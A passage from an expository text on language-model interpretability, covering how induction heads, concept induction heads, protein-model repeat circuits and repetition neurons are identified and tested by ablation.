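| 6 | *seven* | *lamp* | 0 | 0.002 |
| 7 | *oblique* (current) | *seven* | 0 | 0.002 |

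The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total. The exponentials are about 403.4 for *trout*, 20.1 for the marker and 1 for each of the other six positions, which add up to 429.5. The weight on *trout* is therefore 403.4/429.5, or 0.939, and the head's output is roughly $0.94\,e(\textit{trout})$. At the first *oblique* there is no match, so the marker gets 20.1/23.1, or 87%, of the attention, and the head adds very little to the stream.

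Elhage and colleagues tested this account by examining the model's weights. They multiplied the matrices that connect the current token to the token before each earlier position, which gives a table of how strongly each token matches every token, including itself. If the head matches identical tokens, tokens should tend to match themselves, and the table's eigenvalues should be mostly positive. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own score. They did the same for the matrices that determine what the head copies. All the induction heads in their model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both analyses.

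In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described another check, in which his group replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised patterns. For a previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token recovered 99% of the performance that ablating the head would lose. For an induction head, a rule much like the one in the table recovered about 65%, and letting the rule also match on the last two tokens recovered another 10%. The simple circuit therefore describes most of what an induction head does, but even in a tiny model about a quarter is left unexplained.

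Some models seem to get the same result in a different way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a circuit in which the earlier head attends from the second *oblique* to the first and copies its position, and the induction head then uses that position to attend to the next token. In this circuit, the second *oblique* does carry information about where the first one is. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained can't use this circuit, because they don't store positions in the residual stream.

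### Why one layer is not enough

At the second *oblique*, the head has to give *trout* a high score because *oblique* came before it. In a model with one attention layer, the key at *trout* depends only on *trout* and perhaps its position, so the head would give *trout* the same score if *lamp* had come before it instead.

One-layer models do copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues showed that such a model amounts to a bigram table plus a set of skip-trigrams, which are statistics about how an earlier token changes what is likely to follow the current one. In the model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, raising the probability of tokens already in the prompt, but only where the training data made those tokens plausible. In a random string, a head like this might make all four words more likely, but it couldn't single out *trout*. It also causes errors. If one head raises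 the probability of both *keep … in mind* and *keep … at bay*, it must also raise that of *keep … in bay*.

Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the architecture. They let each head blend the key at a position with the key at the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + (1 - \sigma(\alpha))\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that the head learns in training, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. With these "smeared" keys, a single layer can form an induction head. One-layer models with smeared keys developed the in-context learning that they otherwise lack, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual.

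### How researchers identify these heads

Reading the weights is much harder in models with feed-forward blocks, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to tokens that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the tokens it attends to.

The prefix-matching score measures where the head attends. Olsson and colleagues repeat a sequence of 25 random tokens four times and average the attention that goes to the correct positions. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a formula for a sequence of $N$ tokens that appears twice, where $a_{i,j}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$:

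$$I = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

For $N = 4$, the last term is the attention from position 7 (the second *oblique*) to position 4 (*trout*). The idealised head scores 0.94.

The copying score measures how much a head's output raises the logits of the tokens it attends to, relative to other tokens. Olsson and colleagues convert the output into changes in the logits, keep only the increases above the average, and compute how much of the total increase goes to the attended token. The score runs from −1, when all of the increase goes to other tokens, to 1, when all of it goes to the attended token. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head that mainly does literal copying scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying.

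Both scores are needed because a head can have one property without the other. Their models with more than 16 layers contained a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores. Even when a head scores high on both, it takes an intervention such as ablation to show that the model relies on it.

### A sudden change in training

Induction heads appear abruptly during training. Olsson and colleagues saved copies of their models throughout training and scored every head. In all models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared within a short window, at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training data, which was only the first 1–2% of training for the large models. The training loss has a visible bump at the same point.

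In-context learning improved in the same window. To measure it, Olsson and colleagues compared the model's loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so it falls as predictions improve. The difference was less than 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model gives the 500th token, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th.

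The changes in individual predictions fit the circuit well, including those that made predictions worse. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the model became much better at predicting the last part of "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

This is strong circumstantial evidence that induction heads cause the improvement, but something else could cause both. Olsson and colleagues point out that a model might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads along with other mechanisms that improve its predictions. They had only 14 or 15 saved copies of each large model, against 200 of each small one, so they couldn't establish the timing as precisely for the large models. The smeared-key experiment helps to rule out coincidence,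 but they applied it only to small models.

Olsson and colleagues' best evidence comes from ablation in models with one to six layers. They zeroed the output of one head at a time while holding the attention patterns of later heads fixed. In the attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. Ablating most other heads increased it, apparently because the model got worse at ordinary prediction, so copying could help more. In small models with feed-forward blocks, induction heads clearly contributed, but interactions with those blocks may make the size of an ablation effect hard to interpret. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models and relied instead on how similar the curves look.

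They also found that the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens stayed near 0.4 nats from tiny models to the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a text, which this measure leaves out, so a correct explanation of the 0.4 nats could still explain little of what larger models do better.

### What later ablations found

"In-context learning" more commonly means performing a task based on a few worked examples in the prompt. Many researchers assumed that induction heads explained this few-shot learning too. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested that assumption in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, using 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

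Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. If a researcher adds this output to a run without useful examples, the model can often still do the task. They ablated between 1% and 20% of heads of each type, replacing each head's output with its average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt.

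At first, ablating induction heads hurt accuracy more than ablating random heads, as earlier studies had found. But in most of the models, the strongest function-vector heads also had higher induction scores than about 90–95% of all heads. So Yin and Steinhardt repeated the experiment and left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads then hurt accuracy only about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still caused a large drop in accuracy.

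The result was different for the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads, though the difference shrank as models grew. In the smallest models, neither type mattered much more than random heads. This last finding is hard to reconcile with the earlier ablations by Olsson and colleagues, but the two teams used different models and ablation methods. Also, when ablating one type of head, only Yin and Steinhardt left intact those that also scored highly on the measure for the other type.

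*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three newer models: an ordinary transformer, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. In all three, ablating function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than ablating induction heads did, while ablating induction heads had the larger effect on the improvement from early to late tokens. Ablating a larger share of induction heads impaired both abilities more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. So how much a model depends on its induction heads varies with its architecture and training, and a figure from one model may not hold for another.

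Induction heads promote the token that came next last time, which is sometimes the wrong answer, so removing them can improve performance. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that ablating three of the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama 3.1 8B improved performance on tasks involving surface patterns, such as repetition and recursion. The benefit faded as more heads were ablated.

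Induction heads still matter for repetition itself, especially for predicting tokens late in a text, where there is more earlier text to copy from. They may also affect how other abilities develop. In the Pythia models, induction heads emerged around training step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started out with high induction scores, but Yin and Steinhardt found no induction heads that had started out with high function-vector scores. They speculate that learning to copy helps models learn the more complex mechanism. Ablating heads in a finished model can't test this, because the function-vector heads have already formed, so they suggest removing induction heads during training instead.

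### Whether literal copying counts as abstraction

Elhage and colleagues tested their induction heads on a sequence of tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary and repeated three times, which they considered the hardest test. The heads still attended to the right tokens, which memorised word statistics can't explain. Nelson Elhage told Quanta Magazine (2022) that the head was doing something "a little more like abstract reasoning, or implementing an algorithm".

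A sceptic can accept the experiment and describe the algorithm less generously. Suppose that $\beta$ is very large and the current token has appeared before. The idealised head then splits its attention evenly among all the positions that followed it. If $N(a,b)$ is the number of times that $b$ has followed $a$ in the prompt so far, and $N(a)$ is the number of times that anything has, the output is

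$$\text{output}_i \approx \sum_b \frac{N(t_i, b)}{N(t_i)}\, e(b)$$

This is one row of a bigram table. It differs from the old n-gram models only in that the counts come from the prompt instead of the training data. On this reading, an induction head is a word-pair counter. Such a counter would be expected to make the mistake about Mrs Potter, because the count at that point was two for "Dursley" and zero for "Potter".

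One reply is that real induction heads use more than pairs. In the string *lamp oblique trout seven oblique kettle lamp oblique*, *trout* and *kettle* have each followed *oblique* once, so counting pairs favors neither, but a head that also uses *lamp* will predict *trout*. The Redwood result suggests that heads in small models do some of this. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports something similar in larger models, for sequences where the right successor depends on a hidden context. "Context-matching" heads earlier in the model help the induction head attend to the successor from the correct context. Ablating one of them substantially reduced the induction head's ability to attend to that successor, and ablating the whole group hurt predictions much more than ablating random heads.

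That probably wouldn't persuade a determined sceptic, who can say that the model counts longer runs of words. It's better to accept that the head counts and point out that counting within a new prompt requires a test for sameness that works for any token. Such a test is very close to the identity function, which Marcus used as his main example of a rule over variables. Calling the head a counter is therefore compatible with saying that it uses a rule to count.

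The rule may not hold for every token. Olsson and colleagues left the most common and least common tokens out of their test sequences, so a high prefix-matching score doesn't measure how a head treats those tokens. Positive eigenvalues show that tokens match themselves on average, and Elhage and colleagues warn that there can be exceptions. Some induction heads may also specialise in certain kinds of token. The test with tokens from the whole vocabulary is some evidence that the rule is general, but it covers only a few heads on one sequence. A thorough test would report the score for each token, including rare ones.

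One can tell from the head's output in the idealised circuit whether a token is a repetition, but the circuit may not have a state that means "this is a repetition". The entries of the output add up to the share of attention that didn't go to the start marker, which is 0.13 at the first *oblique* and 0.95 at the second. A linear probe would easily separate the two cases, whatever the tokens were. But nothing in the circuit uses that total, and the unembedding matrix uses the output only to raise the logit of *trout*. Millière and Buckner compare this kind of situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent it.

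In a full-sized model, later components could use the total. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* hypothesizes that induction heads detect patterns and then activate neurons that respond to repetition. If this is right, the state the sceptic asks for is downstream of the copying circuit.

The circuit alone also fails on a simple task that requires treating sameness as a relation. Given the prompt *ga na ga, li ti*, which uses syllables from Marcus's infant experiments, anyone who has noticed the ABA pattern will continue with *li*. The idealised induction head has no earlier *ti* to match, so it attends to the start marker instead of *li*.

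## Copying meanings and near-matches

A token induction head can only promote a token that has already appeared. That is enough to repeat *lamp seven oblique trout*, but not to translate a list of words. *Pommes de terre* and *potatoes* have no tokens in common, and the French is four tokens long while the English is two. Feucht and colleagues found heads, which they call concept induction heads, that copy the meaning of a whole word or name.

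They compare their account with a theory that people can read a word either by sounding out its letters or by recognising it as a whole. After a brain injury, one patient read *canary* as "parrot" and *college* as "school". He had apparently lost the ability to sound out words but could still get from the printed word to something near its meaning.

### Finding heads that copy whole words

To distinguish copying a word from copying only its first token, Feucht and colleagues measured each head's effect on the token after next. Their example is the word *waxwing*, which splits into the tokens *w*, *ax* and *wing*.

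1. A prompt contains a string of random tokens followed by *waxwing*. After a line break, the same random tokens appear again, followed by *w*. The right continuation is *ax*.
2. A corrupted prompt has different tokens in its first half, so *waxwing* no longer appears there.
3. The researchers save one head's output at the last random token of the original prompt, just before the second *w*, and patch it into the same position in the corrupted prompt.
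4. They measure how much this raises the probability of *ax* at the next position.

A head's concept copying score is the average increase over a set $C$ of 1,024 names, where $c_2$ is the second token of name $c$:

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\Big[P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted, } h \text{ patched}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})\Big]$$

At the last random token, a token induction head would copy *w*, but the prompt already supplies that token and the score doesn't include it. To raise the probability of *ax*, a head has to add information about the rest of the word to the residual stream one position early, where later components can use it. The simplest explanation is that the head copies the whole word.

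A head could also do this by copying a list of upcoming tokens, whether or not they form a word. Feucht and colleagues therefore repeated the patch with random tokens in place of names. In every model, the largest effect on the second random token was at most a third of the largest effect on the second token of a name. This supports their interpretation but doesn't settle it, because *ax* is a more likely continuation of *w* than a random token is, so even a weak signal might raise its probability more.

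The effects are also tiny. The highest-scoring head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the right token by only 0.0011, about ten times as much as any other head. The scores are therefore mainly useful for ranking heads, and other experiments are needed to show what the heads do. The researchers ranked token induction heads by using random tokens and measuring the effect on the token immediately after the patch.

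They tested four open-weight models: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. Concept induction heads were mostly in the early-middle layers, while token induction heads were more scattered and more often in late layers. Few heads ranked high on both scores.

The two types of head also attend to different tokens. When Llama-2-7b is about to copy *windowpane*, which splits into *window*, *p* and *ane*, its token induction heads attend to *window* and its concept induction heads attend to *ane*. This fits earlier findings that models store information about a name at its last token. Exceptions include the head that ranks third for token copying in Llama-2-7b, which also attends to *ane*. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether it is a token or a word.

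### Switching off each route

The ablation experiments use lists. A prompt gives ten words, then a matching list that stops before the tenth item, and the model has to supply that item. Depending on the task, the second list contains translations, synonyms, antonyms, capitalised versions or exact copies. In one task, the items are nonsense made of random tokens. Feucht and colleagues replaced the outputs of the highest-ranked heads with their averages and scored the first token of the answer on 1,024 prompts per task. In Llama-2-7b, the results were:

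| Task | Without token induction heads | Without concept induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | fails | survives |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | survive | suffer |
| Copying English words | survives | survives |
| Capitalising English words | survives | survives |

Each ablation damages something that the other leaves intact, so the two sets of heads must contribute different things. If only translation had gotten worse, the reason might just have been that translation is harder. English words can still be copied after either ablation because either set of heads can copy them.

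The separation is less clean in other models. Ablating concept induction heads in OLMo-2-7b also hurt nonsense copying, and ablating token induction heads in Pythia-6.9b also hurt translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they speculate that its token and concept routes have not fully separated because Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, while the other models were trained on at least 2 trillion. Some of OLMo's concept induction heads scored high on token copying earlier in training, which is compatible with this idea.

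Ablating concept induction heads in Llama-2-7b hurt its translation of French words less when the words were only one token long than when they were longer. This makes sense because the next token is then also the end of the word, so a token induction head can read the word's meaning there too.

Feucht and colleagues tested how models copy whole sentences. They gave Llama-2-7b a sentence twice and had it continue with 32 token induction heads switched off. The original begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines", and the model wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines". It changed the order of the phrases but kept most of the content. Given a Python loop that collects every second item of a list, Llama-3-8b wrote a one-line expression that does the same thing.

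These are individual examples. The researchers chose to ablate 32 heads because ablating more tended to stop the copying. Llama-3-8b was the only model whose rewritten code was correct. Pythia's version of the sentence lost most of the content, though it copied more faithfully with only 16 heads ablated. When the models had to reproduce an entire list of English words, the ablated OLMo and Pythia copied none of them. Pythia had done fairly well on English copying in the list task, where the prompt already contained nine of the ten answers. So concept induction heads can preserve meaning when literal copying fails, but not reliably.

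*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applies the same distinction to whether a model uses the pronoun that the text paired with an occupation. It treats the occupation and its pronoun as a single unit to copy. Ablating a small set of concept-copying heads caused large, consistent drops in accuracy. This supports the distinction on a different task, although a pair of linked words is a broader kind of "concept" than a multi-token name.

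### What concept induction heads copy

If these heads copy meanings, their output should not depend on the language. Feucht and colleagues tested this by taking the outputs of concept induction heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish to Italian and patching them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then produced the Chinese word for "child". The heads would be unlikely to have this effect if they carried only Spanish or Italian tokens.

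The intervention worked best with 80 heads, so it shows the combined effect of a fairly large group. The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted as correct if it contained the expected word or was part of that word.

Function-vector heads, by contrast, output an encoding of the task. Patching them from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one made Llama-2-7b answer in English without changing which word it translated. But patching them from the Spanish–Italian prompt into the Japanese–Chinese one did not make it answer in Italian. In each of the two Llama models, the same head scores highest as both a concept induction head and a function-vector head, so the heads that handle meaning and task are not fully separate.

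Further evidence comes from the heads' weights. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, added up the matrices that determine what the top 80 concept induction heads in Llama-2-7b write:

$$L = \sum_{h} W_O^{h} W_V^{h}$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $L$ picks out the information these heads would copy from it. The researchers applied $L$ to the states for *Athens*, *Greece* and *China*, and checked whether *Athens* − *Greece* + *China* came closest to *Beijing*. Such arithmetic gave the right answer 80% of the time with $L$ and 47% with the raw states. The same calculation with token induction heads worked better for changes of spelling, such as *coding* − *code* + *dance* = *dancing*. But for comparatives and superlatives, neither set of heads beat the sum over all heads.

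So the heads extract something close to meaning. But none of these tests shows how they find the word to copy, and finding a loose match between two pieces of text is a separate problem from copying a meaning.

### Repeats that mutations have made inexact

Protein language models have to handle near-matches. They learn from chains of amino acids instead of text, and each of the 20 standard amino acids is a token. Many proteins contain two copies of the same segment because an error duplicated part of the DNA. Mutations then change the copies independently.

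Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied how ESM-3, with 1.4 billion parameters, and ESM-C, with 600 million, recognise such repeats. Both models fill in missing amino acids using the sequence on both sides of the gap. The researchers masked one amino acid in one copy and tested whether the model could recover it:

| Type of repeat | ESM-3 | ESM-C |
|---|---|---|
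| Exact, in random sequences | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Exact, in natural proteins | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| Inexact, in natural proteins | 79.0% | 79.7% |

In one inexact repeat, the copies are PYTSAVTQTR and PYRAAVTQTR, where each letter is an amino acid. If the first Y is masked, the model has to line up the copies even though they differ at the next two positions. Pomerants and colleagues masked only positions where the two copies agree, so the right answer is always a literal copy, but the surrounding letters that the model needs to find it don't fully match.

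To find the components responsible, they altered the copy without the gap. They replaced each amino acid in it with the likeliest substitute according to BLOSUM62, a table that scores how readily evolution swaps one amino acid for another. They used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered to the difference between the original and altered sequences. Then they kept only the most important components and gave all the others the activations from the altered sequence. With $L$ as the average log probability of the right answer, the score is

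$$F = \frac{L_{\text{circuit}} - L_{\text{altered}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{altered}}}$$

A score of 1 means the selected components do as well as the full model. In ESM-3, about 14% of the components were enough to score 0.85 on exact repeats, and about 17% on inexact ones. The circuit for inexact repeats also worked on exact repeats, at least as well as the circuits found for those, but the circuits for exact repeats did not match it on inexact ones. ESM-C needed about 25% of its components for every type of repeat but showed the same asymmetry. In these models, exact copying appears to be a special case of the mechanism for inexact copying, whereas Llama-2-7b has two partly independent routes.

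### How the protein models line up two copies

Pomerants and colleagues sorted the 149 attention heads that consistently appeared in ESM-3's circuit into three groups. Ninety-nine attend to positions at a fixed distance, 43 favour particular amino acids, and 7 are induction heads. ESM-C has 12 induction heads among 102. They propose that these heads work with feed-forward neurons as follows:

1. In early layers, fixed-distance heads gather information about neighbouring amino acids. Some neurons respond to a single amino acid, and others to a group that evolution often interchanges, such as isoleucine and valine. Together they build a vector that describes each position and its surroundings.
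2. In middle layers, induction heads use these vectors to attend from the gap to the matching position in the other copy, and copy the amino acid there.
3. Later feed-forward blocks adjust the final probabilities.

Pomerants and colleagues have causal evidence for the circuit as a whole, because they replaced the activations of everything outside it. Their evidence for the individual steps is less direct, since it relies on estimated importance scores and on matching each neuron to the concept that fits it best from a prepared list. They call the resulting account plausible. They also checked that the similarity neurons weren't just a product of using BLOSUM62 to alter the sequences. When they shuffled the other copy instead, 73.5% of the neurons matched to biological groups appeared again.

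The models could still be mostly counting exact matches among the unchanged amino acids. Longer repeats are easier, as this would predict. When 25–50% of positions differed, ESM-3's accuracy was 45% for repeats of up to 10 amino acids and 96% for those longer than 25.

Longer repeats would help even a model that only counts matching letters, as a rough calculation shows. If half of a 10-letter repeat has changed, 4 of the 9 letters around the gap still match. One or two of 200 other positions in a random sequence would match on at least 3 letters by chance. In a 30-letter repeat, 14 of the 29 surrounding letters would match, and a wrong position would seldom match on more than 6. So the effect of length doesn't show that the models recognise similar amino acids.

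Other experiments are better evidence for this. When the researchers gradually mutated one copy of a 30-letter repeat, always using likely substitutes, the induction heads' contribution fell sharply only after 75–80% of the letters had changed. By then only 5 or 6 surrounding letters would still match, about as many as at the best-matching wrong position, so the similar letters presumably helped. Replacing half of a copy with dissimilar amino acids hurt ESM-3 nearly as much as replacing all of it, while replacing half with similar ones did not do comparable damage.

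The models did much worse when mutations had inserted or deleted amino acids. ESM-3's accuracy next to these gaps in the alignment was 42.9%, and ESM-C's was 48.1%. A mechanism that gathers neighbours at fixed distances would have this weakness, because an insertion or deletion shifts everything after it. But Pomerants and colleagues left these cases out of their circuit analysis, so this explanation is untested.

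### Abstract sameness or richer vectors

*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) points out that copying involves both selecting a source and transferring its content. Concept induction heads transfer different content from token induction heads, but they may still select the source by literal matching, since the random tokens before each name in the patching experiment repeat exactly and the list tasks number every item. The protein models select the source by looser matching, but they transfer a single amino acid.

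Language models can also pick out an earlier item by its meaning, though less reliably over long distances. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) tested questions about an item mentioned much earlier in a text. When the question used the item's exact name, Mistral-7B answered correctly about nine times in ten with the item 32,000 tokens back, and Llama-3.1-70B did so at 128,000. When the question described the item in other words, the models did at least as well at 1,000 tokens but almost always failed at 32,000 and beyond.

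Attention based on degrees of similarity could produce this pattern. Suppose that an exact match scores 12, a match in meaning scores 8, and every other position scores 0. If the text contains only one of these matches and 1,000 other positions, the softmax gives an exact match 99% of the attention and a match in meaning 75%. With 32,000 other positions, those shares fall to 84% and 9%. These scores are invented, and real models may fail for other reasons, but the example shows how a weaker match can lose most of its attention in a long text.

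One can reasonably call copying by meaning more abstract than copying tokens, because it treats words from different languages as equivalent. But the abstraction applies to the items being copied rather than to repetition itself. The heads still compare vectors and pass on a particular word or amino acid, so "matching over richer vectors" describes them better than "a concept of repetition".

Copying meanings doesn't help with the ABA prompt *ga na ga, li ti* either, because neither the token *ga* nor its meaning would lead a head to promote *li*. Yang and colleagues attribute the ability to continue such patterns to what they call symbolic induction heads, whose output they say can be thought of as function vectors.

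## Neurons and features that respond when text repeats

The copying circuits described so far find a match and act on it, but the evidence doesn't show that they record that the text has repeated. A feed-forward neuron could record this by being active whenever text repeats, whatever the words. Such a neuron would be a good candidate for the state that the sceptic about induction heads wants to see. Researchers have mostly looked for these neurons in loops, where a model keeps generating the same text. For example, Gemma-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, once wrote *I'm not sure if it's the right one for me* over and over.

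Researchers disagree about why models repeat themselves. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) describes two families of explanation. In one, models repeat because their training text is repetitive, and the best evidence is that GPT-2 models trained on more repetitive text produce more repetitive output. In the other, loops come from the trained network, and researchers usually name copying circuits as the mechanism. The two are compatible, because repetition in the training data also affects whether induction heads form.

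*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports that several instruction-tuned models looped little, but that severe looping returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning. But the studies of neurons and features used open-weight models with at most 13 billion parameters, none of them reasoning models.

### How to find a repetition neuron

Hiraoka and Inui (2024), in *Repetition Neurons*, had four models write their own looping texts: Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B, Llama 3.2 3B and a Japanese model, LLM-jp-3-1.8B. They did the following for each model:

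1. They sampled the first ten tokens at random and then let the model continue greedily, which means that it always chose the likeliest next token.
2. They kept texts in which the same ten tokens appeared three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens, until they had 1,000 texts. They counted the loop as starting where the repeated sequence appeared for the second time.
3. They averaged each neuron's activation over the 30 tokens before that point and over the 30 tokens from that point on.
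4. They ranked the neurons by the difference.

Let $X$ be the set of texts, $s$ the position where the loop starts in text $x$, and $a_n(x,m)$ the activation of neuron $n$ at position $m$. The score is then

$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{30\,|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left[\;\sum_{m=s}^{s+29} a_n(x,m)\;-\sum_{m=s-30}^{s-1} a_n(x,m)\right]$$

The $K$ neurons with the highest scores count as repetition neurons. The researcher chooses $K$, but only a few neurons in each model had very high scores. In all four models, the last layer contained the most repetition neurons, with a smaller peak in the middle layers. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the middle neurons detect repetition and the last-layer neurons make the model reproduce it.

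In Gemma-2B, the activation of the four highest-scoring neurons kept rising over the 30 tokens after the loop began. Hiraoka and Inui take this to mean that the neurons respond more strongly as repetition continues. But a phrase that meets the criterion in step 2 can be 45 tokens long, so the 30 tokens can end before the model has repeated the phrase once. For long phrases, the rise can't show that the neurons' activation depends on how many times the text has repeated.

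The comparison is also imperfect because text can be repetitive before a loop begins. One of the Pythia texts lists *a little more garlic powder*, *a little more onion powder*, *a little more oregano* and *a little more basil*, each in an otherwise identical sentence, before it starts repeating the basil sentence. A neuron that responded to any recurring phrase would have been active both before and after the loop began, so it might have received a low score. The method may therefore favour neurons that respond to exact loops over neurons that respond to similarity more broadly. It would also miss many loops in reasoning models. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) reports that these loops often repeat the logic of an argument in ways that methods for removing repeated n-grams don't catch.

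A high score doesn't establish that a neuron represents repetition. The neuron may instead respond to predictability, since text becomes easier to predict once it starts to repeat. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) measured this by repeating the sentence *The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place* in a prompt. The probability the model gave to each next token quickly levelled off, and the continuation became almost certain. The neuron may also respond to low information, since looping text uses few different words, or to a degraded state in the model that causes the loop. All three would produce a difference between the two windows, so the ranking can't separate them from repetition, though interventions might.

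### Switching the neurons off and on

Hiraoka and Inui generated 100 new looping texts per model and set the repetition neurons to zero from the start of each loop. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the best settings for the method, and worked better than switching off random neurons. They conclude that repetition neurons account for roughly 30% of the looping problem. In one text, Gemma-2B kept repeating *The driveway?* while listing parts of a house as questions. With 600 repetition neurons switched off, it wrote the phrase once, then continued with ordinary prose about what people like and dislike about their homes.

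This is evidence against the degraded-state explanation, because damaging a malfunctioning model further would be unlikely to improve its writing. Switching off the neurons also raised the English models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts a text) only moderately on Wikipedia articles.

However, the random neurons are a weak control. Hiraoka and Inui note that most neurons are inactive most of the time, so setting a random neuron to zero usually changes very little. They chose the repetition neurons for being active in loops, so setting those to zero changes a lot. A large change might end a loop regardless of what the neurons represent. A better control would use neurons that are as active as the repetition neurons during the loop but were just as active before it began.

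Hiraoka and Inui also tried to cause loops. They took 100 texts per model that had not looped and added 1.0 to the activation of each repetition neuron from the 51st token on. The more neurons they activated, the more texts looped. Activating random neurons caused fewer loops but still many, and Hiraoka and Inui suggest that unstable hidden states contribute to repetition too. This control is fairer because both groups of neurons were changed by the same amount, and it supports the degraded-state explanation for a good part of the effect. Perplexity also supports that explanation, since it rose above 100 when they activated 500 repetition neurons in Gemma-2B or 800 in Llama 3.2 3B. They describe the models as severely impaired.

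In one of the texts, Gemma-2B was writing about kitchen sink drains when the intervention on its repetition neurons began. It finished its sentence, then copied sentences from before the intervention. This suggests that the neurons have a more specific effect than damaging the model's output. Hiraoka and Inui conclude that they encourage copying and don't merely make the model produce easily repeated tokens.

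The result also implies that the neurons do more than raise the probability of the token the model already ranks first. Gemma-2B output the most likely token at every step, so that effect alone would have left the text unchanged. The neurons could still be responding to predictability, since what activates a neuron and how it affects the output are separate questions.

### The same neurons in short patterns

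If these neurons represent repetition in general, they should also matter outside loops. Hiraoka and Inui tested this with Nhi Hoai Doan in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*. They identified repetition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by the same method, then gave the model prompts containing ten short items labelled *Foo* or *Bar*, followed by a new item to label. In three versions of the task, the items were strings of letters, some with a pattern, such as *XHXH*, and some without, such as *ZEWF*. In the other two, the pattern was a pair of words from two fixed categories, such as a fruit and an animal.

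The researchers switched off either 250 repetition neurons at a time, from the middle fifth or the last fifth of the layers, or the 3% of attention heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. The table gives the change in recall in percentage points. Recall is the share of items with a pattern that the model labelled correctly.

| Example of the pattern | Middle neurons off | Late neurons off | Induction heads off |
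|---|---|---|---|
| *XHXH* | −4 | −43 | −77 |
| *VDDD* | −2 | −56 | −77 |
| *XBVBX* | −7 | −68 | −75 |
| *grape shark* | −2 | −38 | −53 |
| *pumpkin scooter* | −5 | −59 | −63 |

Neurons identified using looping sentences also matter for strings of four or five letters. Ablating random neurons and random heads together had almost no effect on results for these strings. The late neurons therefore can't just be detectors for particular phrases.

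The results for word pairs make it harder to say what the neurons detect. Nothing repeats within *grape shark*, but the relation between the two words recurs from one labelled example to the next. The neurons might represent recurrence in a very broad sense, or they might just push the model towards answering *Foo*. In the prompts printed in the study, *Foo* is always the label for a pattern. Switching off the repetition neurons made the model better at labelling items without a pattern, as would happen if it shifted towards answering *Bar*. The improvement from ablating induction heads, described earlier, was also limited to items without a pattern. Swapping the two labels would be a simple way to check whether the neurons only favour *Foo*.

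The letter strings don't rule out low information either. *XHXH* contains two different letters, while *ZEWF* contains four. *VDDD* also has two and its counterpart four, and *XBVBX* has three where its counterpart has five. A neuron that responded to a lack of variety could do this task without any information about which letters match.

Ablating the induction heads and late neurons together cut recall by more than 90% on three of the five tasks. The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis that induction heads activate repetition neurons. But if the neurons depended only on information from those heads, ablating the neurons as well as the heads would do little further damage. The extra damage suggests that the neurons also receive information by some other route, perhaps from heads that the researchers left intact.

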